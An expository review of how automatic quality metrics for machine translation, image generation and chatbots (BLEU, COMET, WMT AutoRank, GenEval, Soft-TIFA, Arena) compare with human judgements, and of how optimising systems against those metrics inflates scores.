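BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the words it was likely to get right.

Suppose the reference is "The minister will visit the new factory on Monday". Ignoring capital letters, three possible outputs score as follows, on the usual scale of 0 to 100:

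| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister will visit the new factory on Sunday | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1 | 86 |
| On Monday the minister will visit the new factory | 9/9 | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 1 | 80 |
| The minister will visit the new factory | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 0.75 | 75 |

The output with the wrong day scores higher than the correct one, because moving a phrase breaks more word sequences than changing the last word. BLEU was designed to score whole test sets, where it combines the counts from all sentences and such errors partly cancel out.

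Papineni and colleagues (2002) introduced the BLEU metric and tested it on five sets of translations from Chinese into English, three from commercial systems and two from human translators. Ten native English speakers rated the translations from 1 to 5 without seeing the originals, and ten native Chinese speakers rated them with the originals. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

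These figures established BLEU's reputation, but they rest on five data points in two clusters. The three machine systems had BLEU scores between 5 and 9, while the two human translators scored 19 and 26. Almost any measure that could distinguish human translations from the machine translations of 2002 would have had a high Pearson correlation. The test was therefore good evidence that BLEU could separate poor translations from good ones, but its evidence that BLEU could rank three similar systems was weak.

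### Re-examinations of BLEU

By 2006, developers routinely tuned statistical translation systems to maximise BLEU. That year, *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn) described cases where BLEU and people disagreed. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English systems, the entry that people rated highest ranked only sixth by BLEU. English speakers had edited its output by hand, which improved it without bringing its wording closer to the references. BLEU also underrated Systran, an older system built from hand-written rules, relative to statistical systems. The paper explained that such disagreements can happen because one can often rearrange an output in an enormous number of ways without lowering its score, as long as the phrases that match the reference stay intact.

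In both cases, the underrated translations came from a different kind of process than the others. BLEU had still been useful for comparing statistical systems with each other. Reiter (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, which collected 284 correlations from 34 papers. The evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose machine translation systems during development, but not to judge individual texts, evaluate other kinds of text generation, or test scientific hypotheses.

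Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, asked how much of a metric's correlation with human scores came from a few very bad systems. Using WMT's 2019 data, they removed systems whose human scores lay unusually far from the median, and some high correlations fell sharply. When they kept only the best few systems, correlations dropped toward zero or below it. Correlations were also unstable in small groups of neighbouring systems further down the ranking. The metrics were therefore unreliable for any small group of similar systems, as range restriction predicts, rather than especially weak on good translations.

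Mathur and colleagues also looked at pairs of systems, since a developer usually has to choose between two. For many pairs with a small difference in BLEU, human judgements did not differ significantly. The same was true of some pairs that differed by several points, which researchers would normally have reported as clear progress.

### Trained metrics

Researchers dissatisfied with BLEU trained new metrics on WMT's archive of human ratings. COMET, from 2020, uses a multilingual language model to turn the source sentence, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A smaller network uses these lists, along with their differences and products, to predict the rating a person would give. Google's MetricX works similarly but predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Some versions, such as CometKiwi, compare the output only with the source,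 which is called quality estimation.

The new metrics were an improvement for the systems of their time. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, COMET ranked about 83% of system pairs the same way human judges did, compared with about 75% for BLEU. Developers soon used trained metrics to produce translations as well as to evaluate them.

### Letting the metric choose the translation

Both common methods start with a system generating many candidate translations of the same text. In quality-estimation re-ranking, a metric that needs no reference translation scores each candidate against the source, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

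Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that does need a reference, and lets the candidates serve as references for each other. It selects

ŷ = argmax over y in C of (1/|C|) · Σ u(y, y′)

where C is the set of candidates, u is the metric, and the sum runs over all candidates y′. Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric gives 0.9 for the first and second, 0.7 for the first and third, and 0.5 for the second and third, whichever serves as the reference. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, their averages are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, so the first wins. The idea is that a translation similar to many other plausible translations is less likely to contain a strange error. With 100 candidates it takes about 10,000 comparisons, while re-ranking takes 100.

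The methods are forms of best-of-n selection, and they work only if the metric can tell good from bad translations of the same text. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested this on human scores from WMT's 2025 competition. For about 200 texts in each of two language pairs, they compared how metrics and people ranked eight translations by different systems. The best of the trained metrics had a Kendall correlation with the human rankings of 0.05 for English–Chinese and 0.09 for English–Russian. LLM judges, which compared the translations two at a time, reached 0.23 and 0.31.

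Picking at random would find people's favourite about 12.5% of the time. The trained metrics found it 14% to 18% of the time for Chinese. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge the team chose for its own entry, found it 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian.

These figures are low partly because the human scores were noisy. Kocmi and colleagues report that on the texts all annotators judged, their scores correlated at only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.36 for English–Russian, so even a perfect metric would have looked mediocre. The noise was the same for every scorer, so it does not explain why LLM judges did so much better than trained metrics. Eight candidates from one system might also differ less than translations from eight systems, which would make the choice harder.

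### What people thought of metric-selected translations

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) used BLEURT for MBR decoding in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. Professional annotators who marked the errors in the results preferred them to the output of beam search, the standard method, which looks for the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. BLEU scores fell, much as they did in the BLEURT training experiment described earlier.

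*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used the same technique to look for flaws in COMET. Translations chosen from many candidates using COMET contained more wrong numbers and names than those selected by other methods. COMET was not sensitive enough to a changed digit or a misspelt name, although such a mistake can make a translation useless. Training COMET on additional artificial examples of these errors did not fully solve the problem. The study counted specific errors and did not collect overall human ratings, so it doesn't show that the translations were worse on balance.

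*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested score inflation more directly. Translations selected with a metric scored too high on that metric compared with human ratings, and they also scored too high on other trained metrics. These metrics probably share many errors, because they are trained on much the same ratings and often start from similar language models. Using a second trained metric for the final evaluation, as many papers do, therefore does not fully prevent inflated scores. People preferred translations selected with a combination of metrics to those selected with a single metric.

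Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. They include cases where a developer uses a metric only to filter training data. They found that interference distorted the scores of individual translations even when the evaluation metric differed from the one used in development. Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, ranked systems from WMT's 2024 competition more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs, with the clearest gains among high-quality systems.

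### WMT25: an automatic ranking with a warning attached

The 2025 competition publicly tested this on 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 that the organisers added, mostly general language models and online translation services. People judged translations in 16 language pairs. The organisers could not afford to have people judge every system, so they first ranked all of them automatically.

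Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, built this ranking, called AutoRank, from five scorers:

- CometKiwi-XL, a trained metric that uses only the source
- MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL, trained metrics that use a reference when there is one
- GEMBA-ESA, a set of instructions for LLM judges, run once with GPT-4.1 and once with Command A, both without references

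The organisers first put each scorer's results on a common scale by subtracting the median of all systems and dividing by the distance between the highest score and the 25th percentile. If the median is 0.60, the highest score 0.66 and the 25th percentile 0.58, a system with 0.64 receives 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score prevents one terrible system from shrinking the differences between the others. The organisers then average the five values and rescale the result so that the best system receives 1 and the worst receives the number of systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the usual scorers worked, they used only chrF++, which counts matching sequences of characters and words.

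Kocmi and colleagues warned that the preliminary ranking might favour systems that use MBR decoding or re-ranking, and said the human results would replace it. They explained that some teams had optimised for the metrics in AutoRank, which could inflate their scores. AutoRank combined several scorers to limit this, but the trained metrics tend to give similar results, and some teams had used GEMBA itself as a training reward. The organisers also noted that researchers had mostly tested these metrics on single sentences, while AutoRank applied them to whole paragraphs.

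### How the winner did with people

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its lead was often large. For English–Czech, it scored 1.0, the next system scored 3.4, and the following three scored between 3.6 and 4.5.

Professional translators and other bilingual annotators then judged the outputs. They used error span annotation, with its score out of 100, in 14 of the 16 pairs and MQM in the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the highest average of any machine system in only one, English–Korean. The table shows some of its results:

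| Language pair | Place in AutoRank | Place by human score | Its human score | Best machine system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 1 | 4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 4 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 7 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 12 (tied) | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 21 | 18 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

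(The places by human score leave out the human translations and the systems that nobody judged.)

Kocmi and colleagues write that the system's performance was "considerably lower" than that of the top systems, which is true for several language pairs but too harsh for others. Its median place across all 16 pairs was fourth, and for Italian the difference from the best system was not statistically significant. Among the systems that met the competition's limits on size and openness, which excluded Gemini, it was the best in 10 pairs.

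A re-annotation of English–Serbian translations also suggests that Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system, though AutoRank had overrated it. A translation researcher marked errors and especially idiomatic passages in nine versions of each of 40 documents. Gemini came first on the measure combining the two, followed by Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation. Of the 15 error-free translations, Gemini produced seven, Shy-hunyuan-MT five and human translators three.

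### Did training on metrics cause the gap?

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap "may be due to" the way Tencent trained the system. Tencent used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several outputs for each request and learns to produce more like those that score above the group's average. The scores came from XCOMET-XXL, a larger relative of one AutoRank scorer, and from a GEMBA judge based on DeepSeek V3, which uses the same general method as two other AutoRank scorers. Kocmi and colleagues also describe other systems that ranked lower with people than in AutoRank, at least some of which had used metrics in training or re-ranking.

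The individual scores fit this explanation, at least for the trained metrics. For English–Czech and English–Egyptian Arabic, all three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both LLM judges and the human raters put Gemini ahead. For Czech, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 0.639 on XCOMET-XL, and no other system exceeded 0.608. If the judge used in training had taught the system to exploit LLM judges in general, the AutoRank judges should have overrated it too. Those judges may have been harder to exploit because they used different language models from the training judge.

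However, nobody compared human ratings of Shy-hunyuan-MT before and after the metric-based training, as Google did with BLEU, so the effect of that training is unclear. It may have both improved the translations and inflated the scores. Metrics may also miss the kinds of error small models make, whether or not the models were trained on those metrics. In English–Maasai, the system ranked first by chrF++, which was not part of the reward described in the findings, but people rated it below four other machine systems. However, even the best translation into Maasai scored below 10 out of 100.

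AutoRank also underrated some systems. For English–Russian, human judges ranked Claude 4 fifth among the 18 machine systems they assessed, while AutoRank ranked it twelfth among the same 18. This can happen when the metrics give low scores to a style that readers accept, or when most developers have optimised their systems for the metrics and one has not. The published results do not show which explanation applies.

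### How much of the automatic order survived

The findings do not report a correlation between AutoRank and the human scores, but it can be calculated from their tables. Although AutoRank nearly always put the wrong system first, it ordered 81% of system pairs as people did in the median language pair, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.6. Agreement was highest for English–Icelandic (91%) and lowest for English–Egyptian Arabic (40%). These figures exclude the human translations and any tied pairs.

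Median agreement falls to 68% when the comparison includes only the eight machine systems that people rated highest in each language pair. It is 66% without Shy-hunyuan-MT, so that system does not explain the fall. Much of the fall is probably due to range restriction, since the best systems were close together and annotators could not reliably separate them in several language pairs. Metric-based training by other teams may account for some of the rest.

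These figures cover only the systems that people judged, which the organisers chose partly by AutoRank. The organisers took the eight best systems that met the size and openness limits, then filled the remaining places, usually up to 18, in AutoRank order. If the scorers badly underrated a system, people may never have judged it, in which case the error will not appear in any comparison. The selection also removed most of the weakest systems, which would have been easy to rank and would probably have raised the agreement.

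Agreement also varied greatly between scorers. For two language pairs, it can be calculated from the individual scores in the preliminary ranking:

| Scorer | English–Czech | English–Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1) | 91% | 79% |
| LLM judge (Command A) | 91% | 65% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 71% | 34% |
| XCOMET-XL | 66% | 29% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 62% | 16% |
| AutoRank (all five) | 80% | 40% |

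For Czech, averaging the LLM judges with the trained metrics produced a worse ranking than either judge alone. One cause was Laniqo, which had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score but which people ranked 17th of 19 systems. Two language pairs are too few to say that LLM judges were better everywhere, and a judge may rank translations from its own model family too high. GPT-4.1 ranked its own Czech translations second, while people ranked them sixth. But Command A ranked the same translations first, so self-preference cannot be the only reason they ranked higher with LLM judges than with people.

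The Egyptian Arabic results have a different explanation. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for the Egyptian dialect. Annotators scored most of these translations near zero. CometKiwi receives the source and the translation but no instruction about the target dialect, so it cannot detect this error. It ranked 84% of the pairs in the opposite order to people, probably because it was trained on ratings of standard Arabic. The LLM judges were given the target language and did much better, but their scores were still far too high. GPT-4.1 gave Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations an average of 75, while people gave them 3.2.

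This kind of error would have occurred even if no team had optimised for the metrics, because the scorers lacked information about what the user wanted. But a team that trained on such a metric would have had no incentive to teach its system the dialect.

### WMT26: older metrics overtake newer ones

The 2026 results suggest that the order of the metrics has changed since COMET overtook BLEU. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* report (2026) reproduces figures from that year's official comparison, which covered eight translation directions. The system-level figures use soft pairwise accuracy, which compares a metric's confidence with that of human judges, and the segment-level figures are correlations between differences in score.

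| Scorer | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| LLM judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF (matching character sequences) | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Two simple overlap metrics ranked systems better than three trained metrics designed to replace them. COMET-22 was still slightly ahead of both at the segment level, so it had not simply become worse at measuring translation quality. A plausible reason is that teams now train and select systems with COMET-type metrics and rarely use BLEU. This would raise some systems' trained-metric scores without improving their translations, and would change their overlap scores little.

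Benchmark drift would produce a similar pattern. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 were trained on ratings of translations from up to about 2022, mostly single sentences translated by older systems, but are now used to score long passages translated by large language models. Researchers would have to check whether the trained metrics agree better with human ratings once the systems optimised for them are excluded to tell the two explanations apart.

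LLM judges currently lead, and they no longer have to be large. The official metrics paper is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters outperformed traditional neural metrics at the system level.

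Developers have begun to optimise for this kind of scorer too. For their 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 to write eight translations each of a text. Gemini 3.5 Flash then chose the winner through 142 pairwise comparisons, with pairs shown in both orders. If many teams do the same, agreement between LLM judges and people may fall, as it did for the trained metrics.

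Tencent now uses its own LLM-based scorer, TransRubric, as the main measure in *Hy-MT3* and to guide model development. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, TransRubric achieved 0.920 at the system level on the WMT26 data. For the rankings in *Hy-MT3*, Tencent used two other judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, so the 0.920 does not directly validate those rankings.

Tencent tested those two judges against ten annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. When the judges scored the same translation ten times, their scores had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 between the annotators. Experts used the annotators' own scores to derive a standard for which of two translations was better. The judges matched that standard 59.9% of the time, and the average annotator matched it 54.7% of the time.

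In the general translation results, one judge may have favoured its own translations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, run with extended reasoning, had the highest average of all models under TransRubric, where it was one of the two judges. The same translations came fourth when a different judge scored them using GEMBA's instructions.

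## Image generation, where an old benchmark was re-scored by people

Image generation has no yearly human evaluation like WMT's. But in December 2025, Kamath, Chang and colleagues published *GenEval 2*, which includes a large human re-scoring of GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that developers still used to report progress. The re-scoring covers generators released between 2022 and 2025, all tested on the same prompts.

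### How GenEval scores an image

GenEval has 553 short prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, a colour, a count from two to four, a position (above, under, left of or right of another object), and two objects, each with its own colour. All the objects come from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes.

An object detector trained on COCO outlines the objects it recognises in an image, and the program compares their names and number with the prompt. To check a colour, the program blanks out the background and identifies the object's colour with CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. To check a position, it compares the coordinates of the two objects' boxes and limits how far the boxes may overlap. A generator's score is the share of its images that pass.

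These rules have predictable weaknesses. If an object has holes, some background remains in the cut-out and can change the colour CLIP assigns. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail because the two boxes overlap too much. Even so, Kamath and colleagues report that when GenEval was new, the scorer matched human judgement on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators all agreed. The images came from the generators Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and from a search of a large web collection.

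### The 2025 audit

Kamath and colleagues tested eight generators on the original prompts and six of them on rewritten prompts, in which a language model had expanded a phrase such as "a photo of two backpacks" into a detailed paragraph. This produced 14 sets of 553 images, and three people judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations. The annotators said whether the image matched the prompt and, separately, whether its objects were well formed. The second question was meant to stop them from rating a correct but ugly picture as a mismatch. The majority verdict counted, and all three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the images.

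The results on the original prompts were as follows:

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Human minus GenEval | GenEval rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 4 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 6 | 6 |
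| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 3 | 1 |

GenEval slightly overrated the oldest generator and underrated the newest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, by 17.7 points. Papers often present a gain of two or three points on GenEval as progress. Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap benchmark drift and attribute it to newer generators producing images that look less like the COCO photographs the detector was trained on. In one example, Bagel correctly placed a toothbrush in the sky, and the detector labelled it a bird, probably because COCO's photographs show toothbrushes in bathrooms and birds in the sky.

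### Why the gap grew

A scorer whose error rates never changed would also have produced much of this gap. Suppose it misjudges 17% of correct images and 17% of incorrect ones, whichever generator made them. For a weak generator, the incorrect images that pass nearly make up for the correct ones that fail. A strong generator makes few incorrect images, so nearly every scoring mistake lowers its score. For a generator that people score at H%, the gap would be 0.34 × (H − 50) points. That gives −2.6 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 14.7 for Gemini. The average over all eight generators would be 8.4, compared with 7.7 in the audit.

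This calculation is rough, because the 83% agreement came from a different set of images. But it means that the growing gap between the scorer's results and human ones is not in itself evidence that the scorer now misjudges a larger share of images. The gap has grown at least partly because the generators improved.

Gemini and Qwen-Image have almost the same human score, but Gemini's gap is 6.7 points larger, which constant error rates cannot explain. The scorer failed at least 19% of Gemini's correct images and at least 12% of Qwen-Image's. The look of the pictures probably matters here, as Kamath and colleagues argue. This is the more serious problem for a buyer, because an error that depended only on quality would not change the order of the generators.

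GenEval's scores for the newer generators were too low, so the audit is evidence of drift, not of score inflation, though the drift could be hiding some inflation. The papers that introduced Bagel and Qwen-Image used GenEval as a main evaluation, and for both generators the gap between GenEval's scores and people's is smaller than constant error rates would predict. One possible explanation is that their developers chose versions whose pictures suit the detector. The Flow-GRPO experiment described earlier showed that training on GenEval's scorer has such an effect. But pictures can also suit a detector by accident, and the audit can't show which happened here.

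### What happened to the ranking

Kamath and colleagues do not report the rank correlations below, which are calculated from the audit's published scores. Over all eight generators, the squared rank differences add up to 8, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. Only three of the 28 pairs are inverted. Pearson's correlation is 0.98, even though one score is 17.7 points too low. A developer who repeated only the usual correlation check would have seen no problem.

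The three generators that people rated highest were Gemini, Qwen-Image and Bagel, in that order. GenEval ranked Qwen-Image first of the three, Bagel second and Gemini last. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is −0.5.

The negative value is weak evidence that GenEval misranks leading generators in general. With only three generators, a random ordering would give −0.5 or less half the time. The result also depends on a few images, since people accepted 515 of Gemini's and 511 of Qwen-Image's, and the correlation would have been +0.5 if Qwen-Image had come out just ahead. There is stronger evidence that GenEval misorders Gemini and Bagel, because people accepted 30 more of Gemini's images while GenEval accepted 19 more of Bagel's. The 0.90 is also imprecise, since with eight generators its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.98.

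For the six generators that Kamath and colleagues tested with both original and rewritten prompts, Spearman's correlation between automated and human scores is 0.77 with the original prompts and 0.09 with the rewritten ones. Rewriting helped the generators so much that five of the six had human scores between 92.8 and 96.7, each with a margin of error of about two points. People could hardly separate these five on GenEval's prompts, so a better scoring program would not have restored a reliable ranking.

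The benchmark is therefore saturated, which the drift had concealed. The highest automatic score with rewritten prompts was 87.2, which suggested that generators could still improve. By human judgement, Flux.1-dev, released in August 2024, already scored 95.3 with rewritten prompts.

### Comparison with human votes

The audit asked people whether the image matches the prompt, which is also what the benchmark measures. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the Boogu team's technical report on an open image generator, used a broader standard. It compared six recent generators' scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench, a benchmark with longer prompts, with their ratings from voters on Arena. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 ranked first on Arena but only in the middle on both benchmarks.

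The GenEval result depends on which generators are compared. In a longer table in *Boogu-Image-0.1*, GPT-Image-2 is second of 14 generators on GenEval with 0.89, just behind HiDream-O1-Image with 0.90. On DPG-Bench it is 13th of 17, which conflicts much more clearly with the voters' judgement. However, 16 of the 17 generators score between 84.8 and 89.8, so small differences in score can move a generator many places.

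The team also found that one configuration of its own model, which used a different component for compressing images, scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the version it released and considers stronger scored 0.85. This comparison is closer to a controlled test because the same developer built both models, but *Boogu-Image-0.1* gives no human scores for them.

The Boogu team benefits if readers stop relying on GenEval, because its own image generator scores below several rivals on that benchmark. But the team applies the same criticism to ImgEdit-Bench, an image-editing test scored mainly by vision-language models, on which its best model came first with 4.64 against 4.37 for Google's Nano Banana Pro. The team reports that people rated Nano Banana Pro higher in the team's own evaluations on a range of real editing tasks, and it advises readers not to make much of its model's first place.

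*Boogu-Image-0.1* lists unrealistic prompts, saturation and leaked test data as possible causes of the mismatch, but does not test which is responsible. The mismatch could also occur without any scoring errors, because when two pictures both match the prompt, voters may choose the more attractive one or the one with better lettering.

The team still used GenEval to compare three sizes of text encoder, the component that processes the prompt, in small, partly trained generators. Scores rose from 0.60 to 0.65 as the encoder grew. In the audit, GenEval's scores were closest to human scores for weaker generators. If that pattern holds, this is a sensible use of the benchmark, because the three models were otherwise alike.

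### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues also built a successor to GenEval, so they have an interest in showing that the old benchmark is outdated. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts and 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO. It adds materials, patterns, verbs such as "chasing", depth relations and counts up to seven. The designers measure a prompt's complexity in atoms, the separate requirements an image must meet. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. The prompts range from three to ten atoms, with 100 at each level.

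Human annotators checked every atom (a single requirement in a prompt) in half of the benchmark's images. The best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the atoms right but got every atom right in only 35.8% of prompts. Compounding explains most of the difference. If each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, the chance of getting a whole prompt right, averaged across the eight levels, would be 38%. By the same calculation, a generator that got 97% of the atoms right would get 82% of whole prompts right, so a moderate improvement on individual atoms could close much of the gap to a perfect score.

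The new scorer, Soft-TIFA, replaces the detector and CLIP with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. A template turns each atom into a question, and the program records the probability p that the model assigns to the correct answer. For an image with N atoms, Soft-TIFA combines the probabilities in two ways:

Atom-level score (AM) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Prompt-level score (GM) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

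The second formula uses a geometric mean, so a single failure lowers the score more. If four of five atoms have a probability of 0.95 and the fifth has 0.10, the atom-level score is 0.78 and the prompt-level score is 0.61. A person would mark that image wrong, so the prompt-level score is not the share of correct images. Gemini's prompt-level score on the original prompts was 44.6, while people accepted 31.0% of the images.

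Kamath and colleagues tested how well the scores separate images that people accepted from images they rejected. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted image scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Soft-TIFA's prompt-level score reached 94.5% with Qwen3-VL as the vision-language model. VQAScore, an older method that uses one question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4% with the same model. With GPT-4o instead, VQAScore did slightly better than Soft-TIFA, so the advantage of separate questions is small and depends on the model that answers them.

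Calculated from the published scores, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking of the eight generators is 0.93 for Soft-TIFA's prompt-level score and 0.90 for GenEval on its own prompts. Unlike GenEval, Soft-TIFA puts the three best generators in the same order as people do. With so few generators, neither result shows that Soft-TIFA ranks generators better than GenEval does.

Kamath and colleagues expect Soft-TIFA to drift less than VQAScore because the answer to a small question, such as whether a picture contains a pig, should depend less on the picture's style than the answer to a question about a long prompt. They tested this by running both methods with three generations of the Qwen vision-language model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. VQAScore matched human judgement closely for image generators older than the vision-language model, but less closely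 for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less. The result is encouraging, but the test covers little more than a year, and Kamath and colleagues accept that Soft-TIFA may drift in the same way over a longer period.

Soft-TIFA already shows a weakness in scoring verb relations. For the four strongest generators, people judged 65.0% of these relations correct, while the average Soft-TIFA score for them was 31.4. A generator that gets better at showing actions may receive too little credit for it, much as Gemini did on GenEval.

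### GenEval 2 in use

Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), who developed a rival scorer in *DynEval*, applied several scorers to image collections that people had already rated. Their results support part of the case for Soft-TIFA, the GenEval 2 scorer. On images from the original GenEval, Soft-TIFA had an item-level (not system-level) Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings, compared with 0.48 for GenEval's own scorer and 0.59 for the larger version of the DynEval scorer. On five other collections, Soft-TIFA's correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, which suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on the prompts and images.

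*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) raises GenEval 2 scores without training a new generator. It splits a prompt into separate requirements, checks each one in the generated image, and then edits the image or generates a new one until every check passes or the budget runs out. With the same underlying generator, the prompt-level score rose from 34.16 to 71.46, using an average of 13.6 image-model runs per prompt. The method does not target Soft-TIFA, but it checks much the same kinds of requirement.

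No one rated those GenEval 2 images by hand, so it is unknown how much of the gain people would confirm. Mun and colleagues ran a blind human study on DrawBench, a set of 200 more natural prompts. VQAScore rose from 0.856 to 0.896, but people showed no significant preference for the new method over ordinary generation or three other methods, either for matching the prompt or for visual quality. The study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. It also can't establish whether people would see a gain on GenEval 2, because the method's parser captured all the requirements in 97.6% of GenEval 2's prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench's. The gain may be real but largely limited to prompts written in GenEval 2's style.

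GenEval 2 also has a fixed public prompt list, so developers can tune to it. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used their own prompt sets to show that such tuning can bring little improvement on new prompts. They tried 26 settings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 500 prompts, then tested the best one on three new sets from the same source. At most 14% of the gain over the default settings carried over, and on one set the chosen setting did worse than the default. All of these results come from automatic scorers, but the same scorer was used for the old and new prompts, so its general biases cannot easily explain the loss.

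Harder prompts are also harder to score. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts that leading generators mostly fail, such as one for a pile of 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. On 117 of the difficult questions about the resulting images, a vision-language model's direct answers matched people's 68.4% of the time. When the scoring program first drew boxes or guide lines on the image and checked their placement, agreement rose to 91.5%. Soft-TIFA also relies on direct answers, which may be good enough for counts up to seven but probably not for 23 dice.

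## Chatbot leaderboards, where human votes become the target

The checks on translation and image benchmarks compare scores with human judgement, which they treat as fixed. For chatbots, researchers usually take the human judgement from Arena, where visitors vote blind between two answers. *Auto-Arena* (2024) introduced a benchmark run entirely by language models and compared seven benchmarks with Arena's scores for nine models. Spearman's correlation with Arena ranged from −0.15 for the Open LLM Leaderboard to 0.92 for the paper's own benchmark, with MMLU at 0.56 and Arena-Hard at 0.86.

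Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were using Arena scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. Developers therefore have good reason to optimise for Arena's voters as well as for the benchmarks.

### When the votes move too

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), an LLM judge ranked models by comparing each one with a single fixed opponent, the anchor. Kendall's correlation between these rankings and Arena's averaged 0.48 across anchors, so the judge and the voters put about 74% of model pairs in the same order. In 2024, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 (90% of pairs) for Arena-Hard. The choice of anchor explains little of the disagreement between the judge and the voters, because the single-anchor rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with rankings in which the judge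 compared every pair. The two studies used different models, so range restriction may explain part of the difference between 0.48 and 0.80.

Optimisation could also lower such a correlation by inflating either benchmark scores or votes. In the earlier model, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the benchmark's random error has a standard deviation of 0.48. We now also assume that votes measure quality perfectly until developers learn to please voters without improving their chatbots. The table shows the effect on the correlation if each kind of inflation varies between developers with a standard deviation of 1.

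| What developers optimise | Benchmark and votes | Benchmark and quality | Votes and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The benchmark | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The votes | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Both, in unrelated ways | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

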